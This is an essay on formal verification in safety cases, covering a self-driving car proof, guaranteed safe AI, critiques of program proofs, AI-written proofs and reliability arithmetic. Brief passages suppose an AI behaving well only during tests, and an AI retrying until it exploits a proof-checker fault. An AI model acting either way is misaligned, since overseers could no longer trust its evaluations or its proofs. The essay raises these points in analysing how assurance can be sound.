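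With this method, engineers can check much of the sensing model on recorded drives before the rest of the car exists, and the recordings are still useful after the software changes. An earlier method relied on simulating a finished system. In one example, a car travelling at 60 km/h hit pedestrians at 10 to 20 km/h in 5% of encounters. With one encounter every 10,000 hours, that meant one such collision every 200,000 hours. The requirement was at most one every million hours, so the car had to drive more slowly. The simulation gave the engineers a speed limit but no separate target for each component.

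Severe collisions are harder to address because the proof does not show how fast the car will be going if a component violates its model. On the same 50 km/h road, the limit for hitting someone at more than 40 km/h is one encounter in a million (1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000). Krook and colleagues say only that the other speed ranges have analogous arguments. Unless the engineers can show that most violations lead to slow impacts, the components would have to keep to their models in all but one encounter in a million. A second proof might help if it showed that even much larger sensing and braking errors could not cause a collision above 40 km/h.

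The sum also leaves out the assumption about the environment. Krook and colleagues give no evidence for this assumption and say that someone must validate it for the roads on which the car drives. Read literally, the model excludes a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road, because the pedestrian's sideways speed would then be negative. It also includes only one pedestrian. If events outside the model happen in 2% of encounters, the upper bound on the collision rate rises from 1% to 3%, although the proof is as valid as before.

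Assessors may also doubt the failure rates. For example, the recordings used to estimate the 0.5% rate for sensing might include too few winter nights. The safety case therefore has one premise that assessors can reasonably treat as certain, about how the four models fit together, and four uncertain premises about the car and the road.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar approach for AI systems in general. Their coauthors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system would have three parts:

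| Part | What it does | Counterpart in the car example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world | The models of sensing, acting and the environment |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | No collisions with pedestrians |
| Verifier | Produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model | The tool that checks the proof |

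The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. If neither is available, it can be an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. Developers who are unsure which world model is right can use several and assign each a probability. They might then prove that, according to this set of models, the chance of harm is below one in a million. Assessors could be certain of that claim even though it contains a probability.

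Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because they think tests alone are not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Relying on tests also means assuming that the future will resemble the past. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely may do worse once other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. An AI system that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

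Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but after engineers developed a deeper theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a better argument for theory than for proof, because bridge builders also rely on safety margins and inspections.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to cover the system by including all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximating them. This is much harder for a general-purpose AI than for a car's brakes. To prove that an AI system never harms anyone, developers would need formal definitions of harm and causation, as well as a model of which actions lead to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise and suggest using several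 specifications at once.

Some later work has narrower targets. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. In 2026 it invited proposals for using AI and formal methods in cybersecurity. One project it funds is Keystone, described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). The Keystone team is building software that runs language models for many customers at once, with machine-checked proofs that the software is correct. Such proofs could show that the software keeps customers' queries separate on a shared chip, but not that the language model's answers are safe.

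Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. Infrastructure is easier to verify than an AI system's behaviour because it is largely conventional software and hardware, for which engineers can write exact rules. The essay *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* also favours verifying infrastructure, but warns that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, not how well the specification fits the world.

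### Programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer had made a more general form of this objection in *Program Verification* (1988). Fetzer argued that the word "program" can mean two things. It can mean a text for an abstract machine, whose behaviour follows from its definition, so logic alone can establish what the program does. It can also mean something that causes a physical computer to act, and people can learn how a physical computer behaves only by observing it. A proof about the physical computer therefore needs premises about its parts, and those premises are never certain. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, fully guarantee what a program will do when it runs.

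For example, a power failure or stray radiation could stop the tank's processor from carrying out an instruction to open the valve, and the rules of the programming language don't cover either event.

Engineers could also model the processor and prove that its design executes each instruction correctly, but the manufactured chip could still differ from that design. Each extra proof replaces one assumption with another about something closer to the hardware. This is often worthwhile, because engineers may have far better evidence about a chip in wide use than about a new program. However many proofs they add, they still need at least one premise that rests on observation.

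Fetzer's argument does not show that confidence in such a premise must be low. An assessor can accept it and still be 99.9999% confident in the processor. It matters more for systems with very strict requirements, such as an airliner that is allowed to fail catastrophically only once in a billion hours, because random hardware faults alone could reach that limit. The argument also does little to undermine the work of Krook and colleagues, who never claim that the real car cannot hit anyone and who include physical failures of its components in their sum.

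### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had already criticised program proofs on other grounds in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result in their own work. Some published proofs are wrong, and this process exposes many of them.

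Proofs about programs are long and dull, so De Millo and his coauthors expected nobody to read and check them. They imagined a programmer who puts a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED".

Proof checkers answer much of this objection. Nobody needs to read the 20,000 lines if a short program has checked every inference in them. Many people use the same checker for unrelated proofs, so the checker gets the scrutiny that each proof lacks.

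A checker cannot establish whether the specification matches what the engineers meant. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the definitions, the model and the prover all need outside review, though the proofs do not. Well-known verified programs such as seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler, have had such review. Their developers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile. Other researchers examined the work and built on it, and people still found bugs.

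Keles adds that a bug report is easier to trust than a proof. A bug is a single case that anyone can reproduce, whereas a proof is a claim about every case, and one wrong definition can undermine all of it. The objection of De Millo and his coauthors therefore still applies to specifications and models, and an assessor who wants to treat a proof as certain should ask who has read the specification and the model.

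### Models of physics, biology and people

Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* applies this kind of doubt to AI systems that act in the world. A proof needs exact rules for whatever it describes. Programming languages can have such rules, but physics, chemistry and biology do not provide a complete set that a prover could use. Even if they did, someone would have to measure the initial conditions accurately enough for the proof to apply to a given situation. If an AI system deals with people, the model must also include how they respond, and nobody has exact rules for whether, for example, an employee will follow a chatbot's advice.

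In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal that depends on modelling biology, saying that it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists have not identified about 40% of human RNA, and a proof would also require quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to develop verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

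A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that supporters had proposed narrower guarantees, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Such guarantees are more realistic because a computer can enforce them. A synthesiser can compare each requested sequence with a list, and engineers could prove that its software rejects every sequence on the list. The proof is feasible because it leaves the difficult question, whether the list includes everything dangerous, to a sideclaim that only biologists can judge.

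Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark has argued for provably safe systems, points out that proofs about physical things do not require a simulation of everything they do. One example is a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on an ideal spring, which obeys this equation:

m × d²x/dt² = −kx

Here m is the mass of the weight, x is its distance from the resting point and k is the stiffness of the spring. It follows that the energy E = ½m(dx/dt)² + ½kx² stays constant. Neither term can be negative, so the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. We can prove this without calculating the weight's path.

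A real spring has friction, so the equation is not exactly true of it. The limit still holds, because friction only removes energy and the proof works as long as the energy never rises above its starting value. Engineers can extend the model to cover friction without knowing how strong it is. But if someone knocks the weight, its energy may rise and the limit may fail. Omohundro is right that a simple model can support a strong proof. Dickson objects that for an AI system in the real world, nobody can list every disturbance that might break the proof's assumptions.

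In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro also argues that engineers should design systems whose safety they can formally verify. Krook and colleagues do this when they give the car a simple braking rule. This is much harder with a large language model, because its developers find out what it can do only after training. But they may be able to verify the software around it, such as a program that controls which files it can open.

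### Claiming less and watching the assumptions

The easiest way to answer these objections is to claim only the conditional result that if the car and the road behave as the models describe, the car will not hit a pedestrian. Fetzer could accept this claim, because it follows from the proof without any observation. But it is equally true of a car with no brakes, because such a car does not behave as the models describe. The claim therefore cannot by itself give anyone confidence that this car is safe. The assessors also need evidence that the car and the road match the models.

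Lee and colleagues would judge a proof in an AI safety case partly by how well the verified model corresponds to the implemented system and how clearly the team can trace the proof's assumptions. Formal methods make the assumptions easier to trace, because a proof checker rejects any step that relies on an unstated one. Krook and colleagues note that engineers typically discover such assumptions during modelling and analysis. The team can then write each assumption into the safety case as a sideclaim.

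A checker cannot detect what the model leaves out, though. The model of the road cannot describe a second pedestrian, so it needs no explicit assumption that there is only one. A person has to notice the omission, as in an ordinary hazard analysis.

Engineers can also monitor some assumptions while the system runs. The car can compare its measured deceleration with the deceleration it requested and go out of service if the difference exceeds the tolerance. The sensing model is harder to monitor, because the car has an estimate of the pedestrian's position but not the true position. A second sensor helps, unless fog affects both. Monitoring also has to detect a failed assumption early enough to act on it, which it can't do if a brake fault first appears in an emergency stop.

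*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, and concludes that monitoring is the most mature approach. It is the only approach with demonstrated use in a working product, but its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. In one of these studies, on agents that handle transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete the task safely.

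With a monitor, the team can make the broader conditional claim that the car will not hit anyone if either the models hold or the monitor detects a violation and the car stops in time. Assessors can more easily believe that one of these conditions is met than that the models hold, but they now also have to trust the monitor.

The table compares what assessors can do with each claim about the car, leaving aside doubt about the proof checker.

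| Claim | Can assessors treat it as certain? | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The four models together rule out a collision. | Yes | A fact about the models |
| If the car and the road behave as the models describe, there is no collision. | Yes | A deductive step, but no evidence about this car |
| The car and the road behave as the models describe. | No | The evidence about this car |
| The car never hits a pedestrian. | No | The conclusion that the safety case needs |

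A proof therefore provides a certain premise about the model. It also makes it certain that the system has the proved property if the model fits the system, but not that the system is safe. How much this matters depends on what assessors must assume to apply the model to the world. If the claim is that a program never reads outside its own memory, they may have to trust little more than the processor and the operating system, and they may have excellent evidence about both. They can be less certain about how pedestrians behave, and nobody has a model of a general-purpose AI system's effects on society whose fit they could test in the same way.

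### Proofs written by AI

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Keles, the proofs are a billion lines long. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote more than three million lines of proof about the main cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal.

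In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) explains why AI has made engineers more interested in such proofs. Engineers understand less of the code when AI writes it, so they need another way to know it is correct. AI also makes verification faster. Finally, once writing code is quick, the remaining gains come from making sure the code works.

The new proofs narrow the gap that Fetzer described. Both projects verify compiled machine instructions, so their conclusions do not depend on the compiler being correct. Keles welcomes this but notes that the trusted base is still large, since it includes models of the processor's instructions and of how Linux runs a program. The Signal proof also covers only a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's code library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled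 Signal Harness* (2026). A safety case for the app that cited this proof would need a sideclaim that the app uses the verified code the same way the test program does.

The objection of De Millo and his coauthors has become stronger in one respect, because people still have to read the specifications and models, and there are now far more of them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, which is far too much for the kind of peer review that seL4 and CompCert received. Keles wants people to stop using the phrase and instead state which properties they have proved and what the proof relies on. The announcements from Anthropic and Google DeepMind already do this.

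ARIA's 2026 call for proposals states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is largely true of proofs, because the checker rejects bad ones whoever wrote them. But an AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof might exploit a fault in the checker that no human author would have found. Keles reports that people now discuss this possibility when a new proof appears in Lean, a widely used proof language, and increasingly validate such proofs with a separate tool.

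The statement is less true of specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that when researchers use AI to translate ordinary language into formal logic, the result usually has the correct form but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation could give false assurance, and the checker would not detect the mistranslation.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which AI wrote the model. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, asked Claude to formalise the code of another Anthropic product. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, some of which depended on timing. Tolmach and Klaus are impressed by this way of finding bugs but say it does not yet show whether the code is correct.

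Mistakes in a model matter less to someone looking for bugs than to someone trying to prove there are none. If a bug is only in the model, engineers will find out when they try to fix it in the code. But if the model leaves out a bug that is in the code, the proof may succeed and nobody will notice.

Tolmach and Klaus suggest using formal models as a reference for fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs. Engineers could run the model and the real program on the same inputs and investigate every difference. If the two kept agreeing, assessors would have good reason to think the model covers the program. But this evidence comes from tests, so their confidence should still be below 1.

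## A proof as evidence that software is probably free of faults

An assessor who can't treat a proof as certain can still ask how likely the verified program is never to fail. Littlewood and Rushby call a program perfect if it never suffers a critical failure, however long it runs. On this view, a proof raises the probability of perfection but does not take it to 1, because the specification, the model or the proof tools may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability between 99% and 99.99% credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed program, though they admit that nobody has much experience making such estimates.

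They avoid the word "correct" because engineers judge correctness against detailed requirements, which are often wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the system put the one it judged healthier in charge. That computer calculated the right commands for the pumps, but a fault prevented it from sending them. The mistake was in the requirement for judging which computer was healthier, so a proof that the software met this requirement would not have helped.

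### Never failing and rarely failing

A claim that a program is probably perfect differs from a claim that it rarely fails. Suppose program X has a 99% chance of being perfect, and fails once in 100 demands if it is imperfect. Program Y certainly has a fault and fails once in 10,000 demands. Each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on the next demand.

| Number of demands | Chance that X never fails | Chance that Y never fails |
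|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.0% | almost 0 |

A system's chance of running without failure for any period, however long, is at least its probability of perfection. This is useful for a system that must not fail even once during the life of a whole fleet. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* identifies this advantage and a second, that perfection makes systems with a backup easier to assess.

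Perfection can also be easier to support than a very low failure rate, because a proof is direct evidence against the existence of faults. A proof doesn't indicate how often a fault it missed would cause a failure, which could be once in 1,000 demands or once in a billion. Tests measure failure rates, but in practice only down to about one in 10,000 demands, according to Littlewood and Rushby.

The claim is plausible only for simple software, with a specification short enough for people to check thoroughly. It also applies only to a particular operating environment, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues specify in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*. For example, a program that is perfect on one tank may fail on another that holds a different liquid.

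### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's idea grew out of the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs 100,000 lines of code, which nobody could plausibly call perfect. The secondary system is much simpler and does not depend on software.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the licensing in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The primary system was originally supposed to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators accepted one in 1,000 instead, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim.

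Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two such systems to find how often both will fail, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each of two programs fails on 10% of the hard demands and on no others. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. But both programs have a 1% chance of failing together on a hard demand, so they fail together on one demand in 10,000, which is 100 times the multiplied figure. In experiments, separately developed programs have also tended to fail on the same demands.

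Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by multiplying a failure rate by a probability of imperfection. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand and p_B the chance that B is not perfect. There are four cases:

| | B is perfect | B is not perfect |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | A makes the system safe. | A makes the system safe. |
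| **A fails** | B makes the system safe. | The system may fail. |

The system can fail only in the last case. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The chance that the system fails is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.

These two events are independent once p_A and p_B are known. B was either perfect or imperfect from the day its developers finished it, and which demand arrives today makes no difference to that. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues picture two urns in a later paper, one holding all the demands that could arise and the other all the programs that B's developers might have written. A ball drawn from the first urn has no effect on a draw from the second. Therefore:

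P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The channels may still fail on the same hard demands, but the formula already allows for this by treating an imperfect B as no help.

"B has a valid proof" could not replace "B is perfect" in this argument. A program with a valid proof can still fail if its specification is wrong, so the system could still be unsafe when A failed, even if B had a valid proof.

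Suppose the engineers add a second shutdown channel to the tank, a very simple verified program with its own sensor and relief valve. If the original channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the new channel has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The new channel may also open its valve when the pressure is normal. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk of such false alarms separately, since an unnecessary shutdown can be costly or dangerous.

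### When beliefs about the two numbers are linked

In practice the assessors do not know p_A and p_B, and learning about one may change their opinion of the other. For instance, if channel A fails in testing, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make B less likely to be perfect.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood how the tank behaves:

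| | Probability | p_A | p_B | p_A × p_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers understood the tank | 90% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Engineers misunderstood it | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| **Average** | | 0.109% | 5.9% | 0.050% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0064%, but the average of the products is 0.050%, nearly eight times as high. The first figure is too low because both channels are likely to be bad at the same time.

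Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by estimating the probability C of a problem common to both channels, and assuming that the system is certain to fail if there is one. They then treat the remaining beliefs about the channels as independent:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, which is also a recommended limit for claims about common causes in British nuclear systems. With the tank's figures of one in 1,000 and 1%, the result is about two in 100,000.

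Certainty about the proof would add little. If the assessors treated channel B as certainly perfect, the result would fall only to one in 100,000, because a misunderstanding could still affect both channels. Improving both channels until p_A and p_B were each one in 10,000 would not help much either. Their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over one in 100,000.

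In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) avoid estimating C by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below one in 100,000 and 95% confident that p_B is below one in 100, they can be at least 90% confident that the system fails less than once in 10 million demands. As with other sums of doubts, this holds no matter how the two beliefs are related.

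The remaining 10% matters a great deal when engineers need a single figure for the chance of failure on the next demand. In the worst case, the two 5% doubts come true together, and when they do, A always fails and B is certainly imperfect. The overall chance of failure could then be about 5%, which is useless for a safety system. Bishop and colleagues show that, for the same reason, 99% confidence that a single system's failure rate is below one in 100,000 does not let engineers treat one in 1,000 as certain.

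Assessors can get a better figure if they are certain of upper limits on p_A and p_B, for example that p_A is at most one in 1,000 and p_B at most one in 10. Littlewood and Povyakalo give a limit of one in 100,000 for this case, but they made an arithmetical error, and their formula gives about one in 200,000.

Engineers who can't work out how their beliefs are related sometimes multiply deliberately pessimistic figures and hope that the pessimism is enough. Littlewood and Povyakalo also prove that raising each average by one standard deviation is enough. In the tank example, this means multiplying 0.41% by 20.6% to get 0.084%, safely above the correct 0.050%.

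Multiplying the failure rates of two imperfect channels is not guaranteed to give a valid failure rate for the system, because the channels may not fail independently. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, consider two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands. The assessors are 90% confident that the channels fail together no more often than independent ones would. Because of the remaining 10% doubt, they can claim only about one system failure in 10,000 demands. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, they can claim about one in 50,000, whereas multiplication would give one in a million.

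### Programs that are nearly perfect

A program that fails once in a trillion demands would pass the same long run of tests as a perfect one. Unless assessors have some reason to rule out such programs, successful tests may never make them almost sure that channel B is perfect.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection". A program is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is at most a very small number ε. If a nuclear protection system is expected to face two demands a year over a working life of 50 years, an ε of one in 10,000 gives a 99% chance that the program never fails in that time.

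If q_B is the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect, the limit becomes:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε × (1 − q_B) + p_A × q_B

Setting ε to 0 gives Littlewood and Rushby's result. The first term is new, and covers the rare failures of a quasi-perfect B.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, 90% of the programs that B's developers might have written are perfect, and about 7% fail more than once in 1,000 demands. The assessors know only that the other 3% or so are in between. In this example, ε is one in a million and p_A is one in 10,000.

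| Failure-free tests of B | Doubt that B is perfect | Doubt that B is quasi-perfect | Limit for the system, using perfection | Limit for the system, using quasi-perfection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7 in a million | 5.7 in a million |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.8 in a million | 3.5 in a million |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 0.0001% | 2.8 in a million | 1.0 in a million |

Doubt about perfection stops falling at 2.8% because, in the worst case, the unknown programs fail too rarely for testing to detect. Quasi-perfection avoids this problem, but in this example it gives a better limit for the system only after about 440,000 tests. Since both limits are safe, Zhao and colleagues advise assessors to calculate both and use the lower one.

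A drawback of the formula's first term is that it gives no credit for channel A's reliability. If B can fail at all, it may fail on the same hard demands as A, so the limit for the system can never be much better than ε. With the nuclear example's ε of one in 10,000, engineers could claim hardly more for a two-channel system than for channel B alone. They therefore need an ε well below the failure rate they want to claim for the system, and that requires very many tests.

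One reviewer doubted that assessors who would not state all their beliefs about a system would be more willing to state a few of them, given the legal consequences of being wrong. Zhao and colleagues reply that an assessor who can't supply even these few figures should not make such claims about the system's reliability.

### What tests add to a proof

Verification and testing can also support a claim about a single program. Littlewood and Wright consider two arguments that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One is that the program passed verification, and the other is that it passed 4,602 tests. The tests alone would give 99% confidence in the claim if nobody doubted them or the oracle that checks their results.

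Their model, a Bayesian network, makes these assumptions:

- If the specification is wrong, the program always passes verification.
- If the oracle is wrong, the program always passes the tests.
- If the specification is right, a perfect program usually passes verification and an imperfect one occasionally does.
- If the oracle is right, it detects every failure, and the tests represent real use.
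- A program is more likely to be reliable if its specification is right.

The first two assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, because under them success provides no evidence about the program if the specification or oracle is wrong. In Littlewood and Wright's main example of a benefit from combining verification and testing, each alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and together they leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, though multiplying the two doubts would have given about 1.5%.

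However, the example depends on an odd assumption. Littlewood and Wright expect a wrong specification to make a wrong oracle more likely, but the probabilities they chose make the oracle more likely to be correct if the specification is wrong (71%) than if it is right (38%). The table shows what their formulas give when this assumption changes and everything else stays the same, including the overall 50% chance that the oracle is correct.

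| Chance that the oracle is correct if the specification is right | Same chance if the specification is wrong | Doubt after verification | Doubt after testing | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% (their example) | 71% | 12.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| 62% | 29% | 12.0% | 12.9% | 9.1% |

With the more plausible relationship in the last row, the second argument removes only about a quarter of the doubt, instead of nearly two thirds. In another of their examples, which does assume that the two mistakes tend to occur together, testing alone leaves a doubt of 7.4%, and adding verification reduces it to 6.2%.

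Good news can even lower confidence. In an extreme example, an expert starts with 80% confidence in the claim:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 successful tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The tests alone give 99.96%, and learning that the program also passed verification lowers this to 96.7%. This expert is almost sure the specification is right but gives the program only about a 1% chance of being perfect. The program would therefore pass verification less than 1% of the time if the specification were right, but would certainly pass if it were wrong. Because a pass is more than 100 times as likely with a wrong specification, it raises the expert's doubt about the specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. This lowers the overall figure because a wrong specification makes an unreliable program more likely.

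Littlewood and Wright do not say that real experts hold such beliefs, and this combination seems unlikely for a simple program whose developers expected the proof to succeed. The example does show why an assessor should ask whether verification would have failed if the specification had been wrong. A team could plant mistakes in the specification and see whether verification exposes them. If it usually does, the pessimistic first assumption no longer applies and a pass is better evidence.

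Tests can have the same effect, since a very long run without failures may suggest that the oracle is missing them. In this model, though, successful tests can never lower confidence that a program is perfect, because a perfect program always passes. This is another advantage of claiming perfection instead of a low failure rate. Successful verification could still lower that confidence, because a perfect program can fail verification.

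### Prior confidence and failure-free flight

Aircraft certification requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion hours, and nobody can test for that long. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how such a requirement can be assessed by combining confidence in the software before it flies with the hours it then flies without failure. The initial confidence comes from proofs, reviews and other analysis, and the flying hours are evidence about any faults that may remain.

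Suppose assessors have confidence c that a system contains no critical faults, and it then runs for n hours without failure. Let s(t) be the chance that a faulty system would survive t hours. The chance of surviving another m hours is:

(c + (1 − c) × s(n + m)) ÷ (c + (1 − c) × s(n))

The assessors don't know how often a faulty system would fail, so they use the failure rate that gives the lowest probability of running for the next m hours without a failure. This method is called conservative Bayesian inference. The worst rate is neither very high nor very low, because faults that cause frequent failures would probably have shown up in the first n hours, and faults that hardly ever cause failures will probably not show up in the next m.

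The table applies the formula to several levels of prior confidence. The first row instead covers the case where the assessors know only the system's record.

| Prior confidence in no critical faults | Chance of surviving another n hours | Chance of surviving another 10n hours |
|---|---|---|
| No information | About 50% | About 9% |
| 50% | At least 82.8% | At least 59.5% |
| 95% | At least 98.7% | At least 96.3% |
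| 99% | At least 99.7% | At least 99.2% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the 95% row and conclude that a system with n failure-free hours is likely to run for ten times as long again. Most of that assurance comes from the prior confidence. Someone who is 95% sure the system has no critical faults is already at least 95% sure it will survive any period, and the failure-free hours raise this only to about 96% for the next 10n hours.

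The second part of the explanation is that a new aircraft type initially needs only enough assurance for the first few aircraft and the first few months, not for its whole life. The hours flown by those aircraft then support a longer period for a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to start. By the calculation above, this would support about 100,000 hours in service, or a little over three years for ten aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. If nothing goes wrong, those hours would support another million hours in service.

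If the 95% is justified, the chance of a critical failure from such faults over the whole life of the fleet is at most 5%, however many extensions follow. That is still high for a catastrophe, so the prior confidence has to be high, and its basis matters more than the length of the tests. The flying hours must also come from the same software in the same kind of use. After a major update, the old record is only indirect evidence about the new program.

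A probability of 1 has no useful role in this account. An assessor who is certain that the software is perfect learns nothing from a million safe hours and has no consistent way to revise that belief if the software fails. With a prior of 99%, the safe hours raise confidence a little, and a single critical failure caused by the software reduces the probability of perfection to 0. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that if the final tests or analysis reveal a fault in channel B, the claim of perfection is lost and the engineers must replace the whole channel.

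## Defects found in formally verified software

Verified software can fail even when its proof is correct. Engineers have found defects in five places, and each casts doubt on a different premise of a safety case.

| Place | What a defect there might look like on the tank |
|---|---|
| Trusted base | The processor sometimes skips the instruction that opens the valve. |
| Unverified part | The code that reads the sensor's messages crashes when a message is damaged. |
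| Specification | The pressure limit is the one for a different liquid. |
| Link between model and code | The model allows readings of any size, but the program stores them in too few bits. |
| Proof | One step is false, and nobody ran the checker on it. |

### A verified compression program

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a new version of the compression library zlib, and proved properties of it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level:

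decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test of lean-zip that Claude ran that April. The theorems and documentation had been deleted so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found four inputs that crashed the program and one memory fault, which was not in the code written in Lean.

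One defect was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the runtime can handle, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that into them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the fault if the size of its contents is recorded as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The proofs assumed that the runtime worked, so the defect was in the trusted base, and it affected every version of Lean released before it was found.

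The other defect was in the archive parser, which reads the header of a ZIP file. The parser requests as much memory as the header specifies without checking the size, so a tiny file whose header gives a size of several exabytes crashes the program. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's parser, although the blogger described the code under test as "purely the verified code". The number that triggers the runtime defect also comes from the header, so a single check in the parser would have stopped ZIP files from triggering either defect.

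The absence of memory faults in the Lean code is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it seems. Lean prevents most such faults in any program, so a version of lean-zip without proofs might have done as well. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory faults, but the theorem is about recovering the original data. Unless the test also compared the output with the original, a version that returned the wrong data without crashing would have passed.

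The theorem covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, but an attacker can send any file. Compression and decompression functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The developers proved other properties too, including some about the compression format, and an assessor would need to read those theorems as well.

Earlier tests had similar results. In 2011 Yang and colleagues, cited on kirancodes.me, tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. They found bugs in the unverified front end of the CompCert compiler but none in its verified optimisation stages. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the systems to the network and the disk, three in specifications and two in verification tools. They found none in the verified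 protocols.

### The libcrux dispute

In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a cryptographic library from Cryspen, produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on different computers. Some processors lack an instruction that libcrux uses, and the unverified code that replaced it on those processors passed the wrong arguments.

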